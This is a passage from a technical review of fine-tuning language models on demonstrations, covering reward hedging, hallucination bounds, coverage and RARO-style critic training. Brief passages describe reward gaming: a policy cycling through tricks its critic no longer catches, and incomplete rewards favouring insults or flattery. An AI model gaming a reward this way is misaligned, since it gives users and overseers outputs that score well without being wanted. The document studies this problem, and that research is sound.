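For a million reward functions, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 7,000 demonstrations with two answers and 2,800 with ten. The guarantee of Joshi and colleagues for a single answer requires about 32 million if the developer assumes nothing about the demonstrator. Loose constants account for part of this difference, but Chakraborty and Ma prove that the power of $\varepsilon$ does differ.

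The algorithm never sets a weight to zero. If a reward function accepts the demonstration but none of the learner's answers, the algorithm multiplies that function's weight by $1 + k/4$. If the function accepts one of the learner's answers but rejects the demonstration, the multiplier is ¾. For rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm keeps a separate weight for each of many thresholds, such as a score of at least 0.7. The developer doesn't have to estimate the demonstrator's quality, which is necessary to set the step size in the single-answer method.

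This comparison favours the learner because it scores the best of the learner's several answers against the demonstrator's single answer. In the two-answer example, a user who receives both answers and can't check them is no better off. The result is therefore most useful for tasks such as programming or formal proof, where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Chakraborty and Ma leave open how much an unreliable checker reduces this usefulness.

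They also consider a stricter requirement, that one policy match the demonstrator under every reward function in the class at the same time. A developer might want this if users have different standards. Returning two answers is still enough for the $1/\varepsilon$ rate, but when $\varepsilon$ is small, returning more may not further reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

### Infinite classes and other kinds of feedback

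The bound of $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ is useful only when the class is finite. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) replace it with a number that can be finite even for an infinite class. They define this number through a game. In each round, an opponent asks a question, the learner answers, and the opponent shows a demonstration. At the end, the opponent must name a reward function in the class that accepts every demonstration. The *dimension* of the class is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can guarantee under the function it names. If the game is long enough, the dimension equals the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case.

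For a finite class, the dimension is at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$, but it can be much smaller. Even an infinite class has dimension zero if all its reward functions accept 11 as an answer to every question, no matter how much they disagree about other answers. Pour and colleagues show that the dimension is zero exactly when every question has an answer that all the reward functions accept. A class with finite dimension requires a number of demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator proportional to the dimension divided by $\varepsilon$, apart from logarithmic terms.

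The same researchers compare three kinds of feedback. The learner may see only a demonstration, as in supervised fine-tuning. It may also find out whether its own answer was correct, as when a user accepts or rejects a reply. Or it may see the full set of correct answers. Each kind of feedback has its own dimension, which never grows when the feedback includes more information.

Feedback matters most when no reward function in the class describes the correct answers to every question. The three rules from the savings-plan example, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, show this. Pour and colleagues define the learner's *regret* as the number of mistakes it makes minus the number of questions on which the best rule gives the wrong set of answers. With demonstrations alone, an opponent can force a regret of at least $T/9$ after $T$ questions, or at least 100 extra mistakes in 900 questions. If the learner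 sees the full set of correct answers after each question, its expected regret can stay below 1.6 however long the sequence is.

If the learner finds out only whether its own answer was correct, its regret over $T$ questions can grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. The regret per question then shrinks towards zero, which demonstrations alone can't ensure. This is a theoretical reason to follow supervised fine-tuning with feedback on whether the model's own answers are correct.

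This result doesn't contradict the bound for the gentler update of Joshi and colleagues, which holds for any sequence of demonstrations, because that bound counts mistakes according to the reward functions in the class. Pour and colleagues object that the reward function that accepts the most demonstrations may also accept many wrong answers. For example, a rule that accepted all three savings plans would agree with every demonstration, but it would also count any recommendation by the learner as correct. Pour and colleagues therefore count mistakes against the answers that are actually correct. Their objection doesn't apply if the true reward function is in $\mathcal{R}$, because the bound of Joshi and colleagues holds for every member of the class, including the true one. If it isn't in $\mathcal{R}$, we may learn little from their bound about whether the learner's answers are any good.

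### The cost of computing the vote

The main obstacle to using reward hedging for language models is computation. A direct implementation stores a weight for every reward function and updates all of them after each demonstration, so its time and memory are proportional to $|\mathcal{R}|$. This is feasible for small classes, such as the essay-marking example with 20 criteria, where an ordinary computer can store the million or so weights, if it can also check the criteria. But a reward network with only two 32-bit parameters has $2^{64}$ possible settings, and storing one byte for each would take about 18 million terabytes. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the class size, so it is proportional to the number of network parameters, but the computation grows exponentially with that number.

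The learner also has to find the answer with the most votes among all possible texts. A practical system might instead sample a few hundred candidates from a pretrained model and choose the one with the most votes, but the proof requires the learner's answer to have at least as many votes as the demonstrated one. If the demonstrated answer has more votes than every candidate, the total weight can increase, and the limit on mistakes no longer follows. Chakraborty and Ma leave open whether approximate selection preserves their guarantees.

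Efficient versions exist for some simple classes. In *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, Dewasurendra (2026) studies reward functions with continuous parameters. A finite grid can approximate such a class, but a coarse grid adds a rounding error in every round, while a fine grid contains more reward functions. With $d$ parameters, the best grid spacing gives a total loss that grows as $d \log T$ over $T$ rounds. Dewasurendra instead combines grids of many precisions in a single vote. Each reward function in a grid accepts an answer if the answer's reward is close enough to the best attainable, with stricter tolerances for finer grids. The total loss is then proportional to $d$ and does not grow with the number of rounds.

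This vote still takes a lot of computation in general, but it runs in polynomial time when a single parameter describes the whole class. For example, in a recommendation system where each item has two features and a user's taste is a direction in the plane, one angle determines the reward function. For menus of $K$ items, the running time is proportional to $KT^2$. Dewasurendra tested this version on film ratings from ten users, treating the ratings as imperfect demonstrations. After a preliminary step that reduced the ratings to two features, the computation took 1.7 seconds of processor time. The recommendations had a smaller average loss than those of two simpler methods, although Dewasurendra measured the loss with the fitted model of each user's taste rather than by asking the users.

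Dewasurendra also describes concurrent work by Jimenez and colleagues, who give polynomial-time methods for several classes of logical rules. One class is *conjunctions*, where an answer is correct if it meets every condition on an unknown list.

These classes are far simpler than a neural network. Dewasurendra proves a bound on total loss for networks with ReLU units, a common building block, but the bound is at least three times the number of weights when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a network with a billion weights, it is therefore useless with fewer than three billion demonstrations. The method also gives no practical way to compute the vote.

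Joshi and colleagues expect that a practical version of their algorithm would need heuristics. The algorithm alternates between finding a reward that separates the demonstrator's answers from the learner's and choosing answers that score well under that reward. Adversarial training of language models alternates between similar steps, but it uses one trained network in place of the weighted vote, so the bound on mistakes doesn't apply to it.

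## Copying the distribution of answers and giving correct ones

Maximum likelihood works by *distribution matching*, which means reproducing how often the demonstrator gives each answer. Reward hedging is designed only to achieve high value, so its answers must be good but need not resemble the demonstrator's.

Whether copying the distribution of answers is worthwhile depends partly on the request. The prime question has a few correct answers, all equally useful. People disagree about the answer to "Should voting be compulsory?" "Write a short poem about rain" has many good answers, and few people want the same one every time.

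### When copying is impossible and answering is trivial

Joshi and colleagues separate the two aims with an example in which every answer to every question is correct, so a learner has a value of 1 without any demonstrations. Copying the demonstrator is harder. Suppose each question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and a habitual demonstrator chooses between them with no pattern. For any number of demonstrations $m$, there can be $2m$ equally likely questions. The demonstrations cover at most $m$ of them, so at least half are new to the learner.

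On a new question, the demonstrator is as likely to favour 0 as 1. Whatever probabilities the learner gives to the two answers, its total variation distance from the demonstrator is ½ on average over the possible habits. Averaged over all questions, the distance is therefore at least ¼ for some habit. The same bound holds for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrator to the learner. In the other direction, the divergence is infinite for some habits, because the learner gives a positive probability to an answer that the demonstrator never gives. With the four primes, the average total variation distance is at least ⅜.

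As in the units example, the number of questions has to grow with the number of demonstrations, or the learner could answer from memory. But people can word questions in effectively unlimited ways.

This example proves that any method guaranteed to succeed whenever the reward class is small must sometimes succeed without copying, because the reward class here has one member and copying is impossible. It does not show that copying leads to bad answers, since maximum likelihood also has a value of 1 here.

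### The cost of solving a harder problem

Joshi and colleagues conclude that distribution matching is often the wrong goal. They cite Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, who advised against solving a more general problem as a step toward solving a specific one.

Log loss can reward predicting the explanation more than getting the result right. Suppose an answer to a maths question has 200 tokens of explanation, each with an average loss of 0.5, and one token that gives the result, to which the learner assigns a probability of ½. The explanation contributes 100 to the loss and the result contributes 0.69. Cutting the explanation's loss by one per cent lowers the total by 1, which is more than the learner could gain by becoming certain of the result. If the network has limited capacity, training may use it to predict the writer's phrasing.

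This effort is wasted on the prime question but useful for the poem, where the phrasing is most of what the reader wants. The voting question falls in between, because a reader may care which arguments the writer chooses but not whether the writer prefers "however" to "but".

### Whether copying makes a model invent facts

Some researchers go further and argue that matching the distribution of answers can reduce accuracy. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) begin by distinguishing predicting text from writing it. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write about tuna sandwiches. But if a model writes sentences about who ate what, where and when, most of what it writes will be made up.

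The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Suppose every training document is true and states one such fact. The fraction of the training facts that appear exactly once is then close to the probability that the next document will state a fact missing from the training data, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If this fraction is 20 per cent, a model that matches the frequencies of natural text must make statements outside its training data about 20 per cent of the time. Nearly all of these statements will be false, because false ones are far more numerous and the training data doesn't distinguish them from true ones.

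Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to questions and to models that may answer "I don't know". They relate writing correct answers to the easier task of recognising them. Take any language model and use it as a classifier that accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of plausible wrong answers to the question. Test the classifier on a mixture that is half training answers, all valid, and half wrong answers picked at random. The proof bounds the model's own error rate in two parts:

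- If the classifier accepts a fraction $f$ of the wrong answers, the model gives each of those a probability above $1/E$. Together they make up at least a fraction $f$ of its output.
- If the classifier rejects a fraction $g$ of the training answers, then about the same fraction of the model's own output must also fall below the threshold, provided that the model is calibrated. With $V$ valid answers, at most $V/E$ of this low-probability output can be valid, so the rest is wrong.

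The classifier's error rate, $e$, is half of $f + g$. The model's error rate is therefore at least

$$2e - \frac{V}{E} - \beta,$$

where $\beta$ is the calibration gap, the difference between how often training answers and the model's answers exceed the threshold.

Log loss tends to make this gap small. If the model's answers exceeded the threshold too rarely, multiplying the probability of every answer above it by a constant slightly greater than 1 would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this change has size $\beta$, so training that reaches a minimum must close the gap if the model can represent the change.

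For arbitrary facts, they prove that with probability at least 99 per cent the error rate is at least

$$s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\log m}{\sqrt{m}} - \beta.$$

Here $s$ is the fraction of the $m$ training examples whose question was answered exactly once, not counting "I don't know". A birthday has 364 wrong dates. For a perfectly calibrated model with $s = 0.2$ and 100 million examples, at least 18 per cent of answers are wrong. With 10,000 examples, a common size for a fine-tuning set, the third term is 0.90 and the bound gives no information. So the theorem is more relevant to pretraining than to fine-tuning, although the same pressure may exist in both.

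The argument doesn't apply to the prime question, because a learner can find the rule that separates primes from other numbers. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on such systematic facts, or on facts that appear many times in the training data. The argument is also weak for the poem, because most plausible poems are valid and $V/E$ is large. In an answer about compulsory voting, it applies to details such as the turnout at a little-known election, but not to the opinion.

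### What the argument about invented facts implies

Kalai and colleagues don't regard these errors as inevitable. They describe a system that answers from a fixed database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know". It never invents anything, but it is badly calibrated. They also point to OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala caution that their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration, which applies to the facts a model writes unprompted.

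An exact copy of an error-free demonstrator would make no errors. Copying the distribution conflicts with giving correct answers when the learner cannot infer the demonstrator's facts, such as the opening years of little-known bridges. The demonstrator's class is then too large to meet the smallness condition of the standard guarantee. The theorem is a consequence of that failure, not a separate objection to maximum likelihood.

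Aiming for high value doesn't automatically solve the problem. If a correct date scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess is always at least as good as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. Joshi and colleagues cite developers' use of benchmarks to evaluate models as evidence that value is the real aim, but most of these benchmarks reward guessing.

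As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose changing the reward. Each question would state a confidence threshold $t$, and a correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these scores become 0 for a wrong answer, $t$ for "I don't know" and 1 for a correct answer. With $t = 0.75$, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. But the scheme depends on a reliable judge of correctness. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that learned reward models can be poor proxies for truthfulness, and that training against them may encourage answers that merely sound plausible.

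### Coverage for later training

One argument for matching treats fine-tuning as preparation. If a later stage will sample several answers and keep the best, or use reinforcement learning to make good answers more common, the model must first give good answers a reasonable probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the *coverage profile*,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\hat\pi) = \Pr\left[\frac{\tilde\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

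where the question comes from $\mathcal{D}$ and the answer from the demonstrator. It is the probability that the demonstrator gives an answer that is at least $N$ times less likely to come from the learner. Smaller is better.

Suppose the random demonstrator gives each of the four primes with probability ¼, while the learner answers 11 with probability 0.97 and each of the other three with probability 0.01. For 13, 17 and 19, the ratio of the demonstrator's probability to the learner's is 25, so $\mathrm{Cov}_{10}$ is 0.75 and $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is 0. There is a 63 per cent chance that 19 appears at least once in 100 samples from the learner.

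This matters if the standard changes later, for example if users turn out to want the largest prime below 20. A learner that always answers 11 was perfectly accurate under the old standard but is now always wrong, and reinforcement learning can't increase the probability of an answer that never appears. A copy of the random demonstrator answers 19 a quarter of the time, so a set of 11 samples has about a 96 per cent chance of including it.

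Chen and colleagues prove that, if someone can check the answers, the best of about $N$ samples falls short of a good policy by roughly that policy's $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. The demonstrator needn't always be right. For example, if it is right 10 per cent of the time and $\mathrm{Cov}_{N/10}$ is 0.01, the best of about $N$ samples is wrong on at most about 10 per cent of questions. The $1/\kappa$ guarantee for maximum likelihood over uniform policies is a weak result of the same kind.

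### Why coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is the average log loss on new examples. Subtracting the demonstrator's own average loss leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the mean of the logarithm of the ratio above. Coverage instead depends on how often the ratio is large. A low divergence ensures good coverage, because

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\hat\pi) \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\log(N/e)},$$

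where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence over whole answers. But this bound can be very weak. If the divergence is 0.01 per token, a 500-token answer has a divergence of 5, and guaranteeing a coverage profile of at most 0.1 takes an $N$ of about $10^{22}$.

A single rare answer can explain the gap. The earlier demonstrator gives an unusual answer one time in a thousand, but suppose the learner can now choose any probabilities for the standard and unusual answers. There is a 61 per cent chance that the unusual answer doesn't appear in 500 demonstrations. If it doesn't appear, maximum likelihood gives it a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite. Yet the learner misses only 0.1 per cent of the demonstrator's answers, so $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is 0.001 for every $N$ above 1.

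The main theorem of Chen and colleagues turns this observation into a guarantee. If the demonstrator is in the policy class and $N$ is at least 8, maximum likelihood satisfies, up to constant factors and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{1}{\log N}\left(\frac{\log\mathcal{N}(\eta)}{m} + \eta\right) + \frac{\log\mathcal{N}(c\log N) + \log(1/\delta)}{m}$$

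for any precision $\eta$. Here $\mathcal{N}$ is a covering number, much like the one in the standard guarantee, and $c$ is a constant.

The proof uses the fact that, under log loss, a policy that makes an example's answer $N$ times less likely than the demonstrator does incurs $\log N$ more loss on that example. The maximum likelihood policy's total loss is no higher than the demonstrator's, so it must make up the difference on other examples. It can do so only by chance, and for a finite class the amount it can make up is of order $\log|\Pi|$. There can therefore be only about $\log|\Pi|/\log N$ such examples. With a million policies and $N = 1{,}000$, that is about two, ignoring constants. The other term in the theorem comes from extending this conclusion to new questions. It depends on a coarse count of the policies, which treats two as the same unless their probabilities for some answer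 differ by a large factor.

Neither term explicitly contains the length of the answer. By contrast, Chen and colleagues construct a model with only one adjustable weight where the divergence can grow with length. For this model, any method that picks a policy from the class has at least a one-in-four chance of a divergence of $H/4m$ or more, where $H$ is the number of tokens. Coverage for the same kind of model depends only logarithmically on $H$.

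The standard guarantee already bounded coverage without a factor for length. An answer with a ratio of at least $N$ contributes at least $(1 - 1/\sqrt{N})^2$ times its probability to the squared Hellinger distance, so $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is at most about 1.23 times the squared distance. The theorem adds that coverage can keep improving as $N$ grows, though Chen and colleagues also construct classes for which a larger $N$ doesn't help until it is enormous.

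In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, divergence after training grew in proportion to the length of the answer, while coverage showed no dependence on length. During training, divergence fell steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage also predicted the success of the best of $N$ samples better than divergence did. However, the theorem assumes that training exactly maximizes the likelihood. Under ordinary gradient descent with one pass through the data, coverage can provably get worse in proportion to length. Dividing each update by its size provably removes this dependence.

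### What coverage requires of the demonstrator and the learner

The theorem assumes that the demonstrator belongs to the policy class, and without this assumption coverage can fail as badly as accuracy. If the class contains only policies A and B from the earlier misspecification example, one unusual answer makes maximum likelihood choose B, which picks at random from a million strings. For $N = 1{,}000$, the coverage profile is 1 under B and 0.001 under A. If the class also contained every mixture of A and B, maximum likelihood would put about 99.9 per cent of the weight on A, and the coverage profile would be 0.001 again. Chen and colleagues prove that classes closed under mixing have this advantage in general, but a neural network's policies don't usually form such a class.

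Good coverage is also a much weaker condition than matching the demonstrator's distribution. A learner that gives each of the four primes with probability ⅛ and answers 15 the rest of the time is wrong half the time, but its ratio is never above 2, so $\mathrm{Cov}_3$ is 0. Coverage is therefore a reason to use log loss when a later stage can remove wrong answers, but not to send the fitted model's samples directly to users.

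The argument also applies to the other requests if a later stage can judge the answers. For the poem, a model that retains many styles gives an editor more to choose from. For the voting question, a model that retains arguments from both sides keeps them available until the developer decides what a good answer should contain. Reward hedging can also return several answers, but it selects them for the reward functions in $\mathcal{R}$ and gives no guarantee under a standard outside that set.

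### Variety and the spread of opinion

Some uses of a model seem to require matching the demonstrators' distribution of answers, because they depend on the answers as a collection. Suppose 60 per cent of the demonstrators argue for compulsory voting and 40 per cent argue against it. A researcher who uses the model to simulate a survey of 1,000 people wants about 600 answers in favour and 400 against. A model that gave the same answer every time would be useless for this, even if that answer were very good.

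A reward function that scores one answer at a time can't express this need. A policy's value on a question can't exceed the reward of the best answer, so always giving that answer is optimal, and no such reward function can make a 60–40 mixture better than both of its parts. For example, if the reward is the chance that an answer agrees with a randomly chosen demonstrator, a model that always argues in favour earns 0.6, while one that reproduces the 60–40 split earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so maximising value removes the minority view completely.

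Sampling from the distribution of human answers is a strange way to answer a single reader, though, because the reader gets an argument for one side, chosen by chance, with no sign that many people disagree. Joshi and colleagues argue that when there is no consensus, a model should give a fuller answer that expresses the uncertainty, rather than try to match the views of a particular training population. I find this convincing for a person who asks once and wants to understand the issue. It doesn't help the researcher with the simulated survey, unless a stated estimate of 60 per cent could replace the sampled answers.

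Matching also copies the opinions of whoever wrote the examples. If the writers are contractors from one country, a perfect copy reproduces their split of opinion, which may differ from the split the researcher wants to study. On an issue that no example covers, the learner must infer the split from answers on other issues. It can do this only if opinions follow some pattern across issues, and it needs an assumption about what that pattern is.

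Answers to a request for a poem should vary, but they don't need to match exact frequencies. If any good poem earns full reward, a model can achieve a value of 1 by giving the same excellent poem to 1,000 people who ask for one about rain. One remedy is to treat the whole batch of poems as a single answer and reduce its reward for repetition. Matching the demonstrator's distribution provides variety without anyone having to define it, but readers don't care whether the model writes sonnets 15 or 20 per cent of the time.

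Variety can conflict with correctness. Kalai and colleagues describe theoretical work by others showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. A developer might accept some weak poems in return for a wider range, but range has no use in answering the prime question, so it wouldn't justify even a small loss of accuracy there.

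### Staying within what a trusted demonstrator would do

Some people also defend matching mainly for safety reasons. If people trust the demonstrator, they have reason to trust a system that behaves the same way. Better training makes such a system harder to distinguish from the demonstrator, whereas better training to maximise a reward may produce high-scoring behaviour that nobody wanted.

Imitating demonstrators and maximizing reward can lead to different answers when the reward function is incomplete. If it accepts any reply that contains a correct prime, the number 13 followed by an insult earns full reward, although no demonstrator would write that. If it scores poems only for quality, copying a famous poem word for word may earn full reward. If it scores answers about voting by the reader's approval, flattery may score higher than a balanced account. A model that closely imitates careful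 writers avoids all these answers, even if nobody thought to forbid them.

This rests on the guarantee for maximum likelihood, with "harmful" in place of "incorrect". If the demonstrator gives a harmful answer with probability $b$, the learner does so with probability at most $2b + D_H^2$. The bound holds simultaneously for every definition of harm, whereas reward hedging protects only against harms that the reward functions in $\mathcal{R}$ penalise.

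When harm is rare, copying error makes up most of the bound on how often the learner causes it. Suppose the demonstrator causes harm once in a million answers. With a class of a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 95 per cent confidence, the copying error $D_H^2$ is at most 0.0105, which guarantees only that the learner causes harm in at most about one in 95 answers. Lowering the bound on copying error to one in a million would take about 105 million demonstrations.

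Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an agent that tries to choose its actions from the same distribution as a demonstrator. They allow the demonstrator and the environment to be entirely general and to behave randomly. The agent has no separate training phase and keeps learning while it acts, because its actions may lead to situations unlike those in earlier demonstrations.

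A learner still needs a class of candidate policies, however general the demonstrator is. The class could include every policy that a computer program can describe, with less weight on longer programs, and almost any demonstrator would then belong to it. But the number of demonstrations needed for a close copy would grow with the length of the shortest program that describes the demonstrator, and no computer could search the whole class. A practical learner uses a much narrower class, such as the policies that one neural network can represent, and the safety argument then requires the demonstrator to be in that class or very close to it.

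### When the learner can't copy well

*Against mimicry*, an essay on the AI alignment website Arbital, calls an agent that predicts and then does what its user would do a "copycat". It presents the idea as more sensible than it first appears but still seriously flawed. Because a person is never in the machine's situation, the essay suggests letting the person operate the system by remote control, so that the person's outputs have the same format as the machine's. If the person has information the machine lacks, the machine's predictions have to allow for it.

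Imitating a demonstrator's confidence is unsafe when the demonstrator's answers rely on knowledge the learner lacks. Suppose a pharmacist answers questions about doses from memory, and the learner can't tell which of 20 plausible doses is right for a new drug. The learner minimises its log loss by giving each dose a probability of 1/20, for an average loss of 3.0. If it instead said "Ask a pharmacist" 90 per cent of the time and split the rest evenly among the doses, its loss would rise to 5.3, because the pharmacist never writes that. Yet the copy with the lower loss names a wrong dose 95 per cent of the time, while the other does so less than 10 per cent of the time.

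Log loss also penalises only lightly answers that the demonstrator would never give. A learner that omits an answer the demonstrator gives one time in a hundred has an infinite loss, while one that copies the demonstrator 99 per cent of the time and makes up an answer the other 1 per cent of the time adds only 0.01 to its average loss. Log loss therefore helps with coverage, which requires the learner to keep the demonstrator's answers, but gives much weaker protection for safety, which requires the learner not to add others.

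A developer could reduce these risks by letting the learner pass a question to the demonstrator when the policies that still fit the examples disagree. The developer could also rewrite the demonstrations so that the answer is "I don't know" wherever the learner lacks the necessary knowledge. The demonstrator would then be less knowledgeable but easier to copy, and a close copy would be safe. The developer would first have to find out what the learner knows.

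## Experiments with language models trained from demonstrations

A direct test of the assumption that the demonstrator comes from a simple policy class would fine-tune one model on several sets of correct answers that differ only in how complicated the writers' habits are. The experiments below instead compare supervised fine-tuning with methods that learn a reward function, or change the fine-tuning loss. If a learned reward gives better results, the reason may be that the demonstrator was too complicated to copy while the rule for correctness was simple. But such methods usually also use more computation, train the model on its own samples, let it reason before it answers and add a critic, and any of these alone could raise the scores.

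### Training a policy against a critic

Many expert answers come without the reasoning behind them. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, point out that this makes maximum likelihood hard to apply to a model that reasons before it answers. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every chain of reasoning that the model might have written first, which has far too many terms to compute. Cai and colleagues therefore let the model write its own reasoning and train it by reinforcement learning. The reward comes from a critic, which learns from the demonstrations what expert answers look like. In their method, RARO, a single language model plays both the policy and the critic. Each round of training has four steps:

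1. As the policy, the model reads a question and writes 16 attempts, each with its own reasoning and answer.
2. As the critic, it sees one of these answers beside the expert's, reasons about the pair, and either picks the answer it believes is the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the policy earns 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer instead. On the maths tasks, a tie earns the critic 0.55 and the policy 0.6.
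4. A reinforcement learning update makes the model more likely to produce the outputs that earned more, in both roles.

With these payoffs, a critic's best choice is to declare a tie when its confidence is below 55 per cent. Without that option, it would have to guess between two equally good answers, and the policy's reward would depend on chance.

In reward hedging, the weights reflect every earlier mistake, but further training can erase what a critic learned from earlier mistakes. Cai and colleagues found that the policy cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected, so they draw half of the critic's comparisons from a store of earlier answers. Without the store, accuracy on one maths task fell from 41.3 to 35.4 per cent.

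The derivation of the method still starts from maximum likelihood. Suppose the policy maximises a reward $r$ but pays a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy is then

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Cai and colleagues look for the reward function whose policy $\pi_r$ gives the expert answers the highest likelihood. The policy class therefore has one policy for each reward function. With 0-1 rewards and a very small $\beta$, each policy chooses among the correct answers in the same proportions as the starting model. Using this class therefore means assuming something about how the demonstrator chooses, as it does with the class of uniform policies. The derivation covers a critic that is given one answer at a time, so it doesn't fully justify the side-by-side comparisons that RARO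 uses.

### How much the critic helped

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on three kinds of task. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 wrote the demonstrations. For DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 maths problems, the researchers kept only the final answers. For the poetry task, they took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's collection and had GPT-5 write a matching request for each one. GPT-5 also judged the model's poems by choosing between each one and the original.

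The values below are the percentage of correct answers for the maths tasks and the percentage of wins against the original for poetry. The last column shows results for reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers.

| Task and model size | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | With answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
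| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 1.5B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 7.8 | – |
| Poetry, 3B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 17.2 | – |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

RARO did better than supervised fine-tuning in every row, and in most rows the gap was much larger than the statistical error. But the fine-tuned model learned to give answers without any reasoning, and on Countdown RARO's whole advantage depended on having enough tokens to reason. The fine-tuned model scored 40.7 whatever the limit on its output length, while RARO scored 33.1 with a limit of 256 tokens, matched the fine-tuned model at 512 and reached 54.4 at 2,048.

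To give supervised fine-tuning the same room to reason, the researchers asked the untrained model to write an explanation for each expert answer, then fine-tuned on the explanations and answers together. The largest model scored 48.6 on DeepMath, which closes about two-fifths of the gap to RARO, but on Countdown the change reduced the score to 12.5. The untrained model could solve only 2 per cent of the Countdown puzzles, so its explanations were probably poor, and good ones might have led to a much higher score.

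A more informative comparison is with a method that also trains the model to reason by reinforcement learning on its own outputs, but has no critic. It rewards the model based on the probability the model gives to the expert's exact answer after reasoning. RARO beat this method on DeepMath by 3.6, 6.0 and 8.2 points as the models got larger. On poetry, at the largest size, the method without a critic won 3.9 per cent of comparisons and RARO won 25.0 per cent.

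The poetry result is what someone sceptical of distribution matching would expect, since the probability of one particular poem is weak evidence of whether a different poem is good. Countdown puzzles also have more than one solution. For example, with the numbers 19, 11, 48 and 6, both 48/(19 − (11 + 6)) and 48/(19 − 11 − 6) equal 24. The method without a critic scored only 2.2 on Countdown. Cai and colleagues offer another explanation, that the untrained model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative.

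RARO's critic also has an advantage because it reasons before it judges. When the researchers removed this reasoning, the critic rated every pair a tie, and the 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath fell to 35.9 per cent, about the same as after supervised fine-tuning. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how much of RARO's gain comes from a better target and how much from a better critic.

DeepMath is a poor test of the demonstrator class assumption because the demonstrations contain only final answers, and each problem has one correct answer. A demonstrator who is always right can vary only the notation, so there is no complicated habit to copy. The critic can also compare the policy's answer with the expert's, which is close to having an answer key. With a critic that saw only one answer at a time, the smallest model scored 36.9, compared with 41.3 for the full method.

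Poetry is a better test because the poems come from many writers and each request has many good responses. A model that copied the poets perfectly would win about half of the comparisons, but the fine-tuned model won only 5.9 per cent, so it failed to copy them. This could be because the poets were too varied, the model was too small, or it had to start writing without a plan, whereas the RARO models planned their themes and style first. RARO's training was also less stable than on the maths tasks, with scores that rose and fell as the policy and critic adapted to each other.

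The computation also differed. Cai and colleagues used 8 processors for supervised fine-tuning and 32 for RARO with the largest model, and they didn't compare the two methods at equal total computation.

### Keeping the critic from learning the expert's style

A critic can often distinguish expert solutions from the model's by wording alone. If experts write short solutions and the model writes long ones, the critic can reward short solutions without assessing the mathematics. The policy would then learn the experts' habits, which learning a reward was supposed to avoid.

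Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this by changing the critic's examples of good and bad solutions. Their demonstrations include complete solutions with reasoning. The good examples are the expert's solutions and any of the policy's solutions that reach the same final answer as the expert's. The bad examples are the policy's solutions that reach a different answer and corrupted versions of the expert's solutions. To corrupt a solution to an arithmetic problem, they change a number, replace an operation such as + with −, or swap the final answer with an earlier number. For medical and general science questions, they have a language model write plausible arguments for wrong answers.

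Both groups now contain text by the expert and text by the policy, so style is a much weaker clue. The critic learns to estimate the probability $D$ that a solution belongs to the good group, and the policy's reward is $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$. The reward is about 2.2 when $D = 0.9$, 0 when $D = 0.5$ and about −2.2 when $D = 0.1$.

To test which parts of this design mattered, the researchers trained a 3B Qwen2.5 model on the school maths problems of GSM8K. The model solved 31 per cent of the test problems with the simple labels "expert" and "policy", and 56 per cent with labels based on the final answer. Adding corrupted solutions left the policy's score between 56 and 58 per cent but improved the critic. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, the critic ranked the correct one higher 62 per cent of the time with the simple labels, 77 per cent with labels based on the answer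 and 85 per cent with all the corruptions. The correlation between the critic's reward and the format of the solution fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

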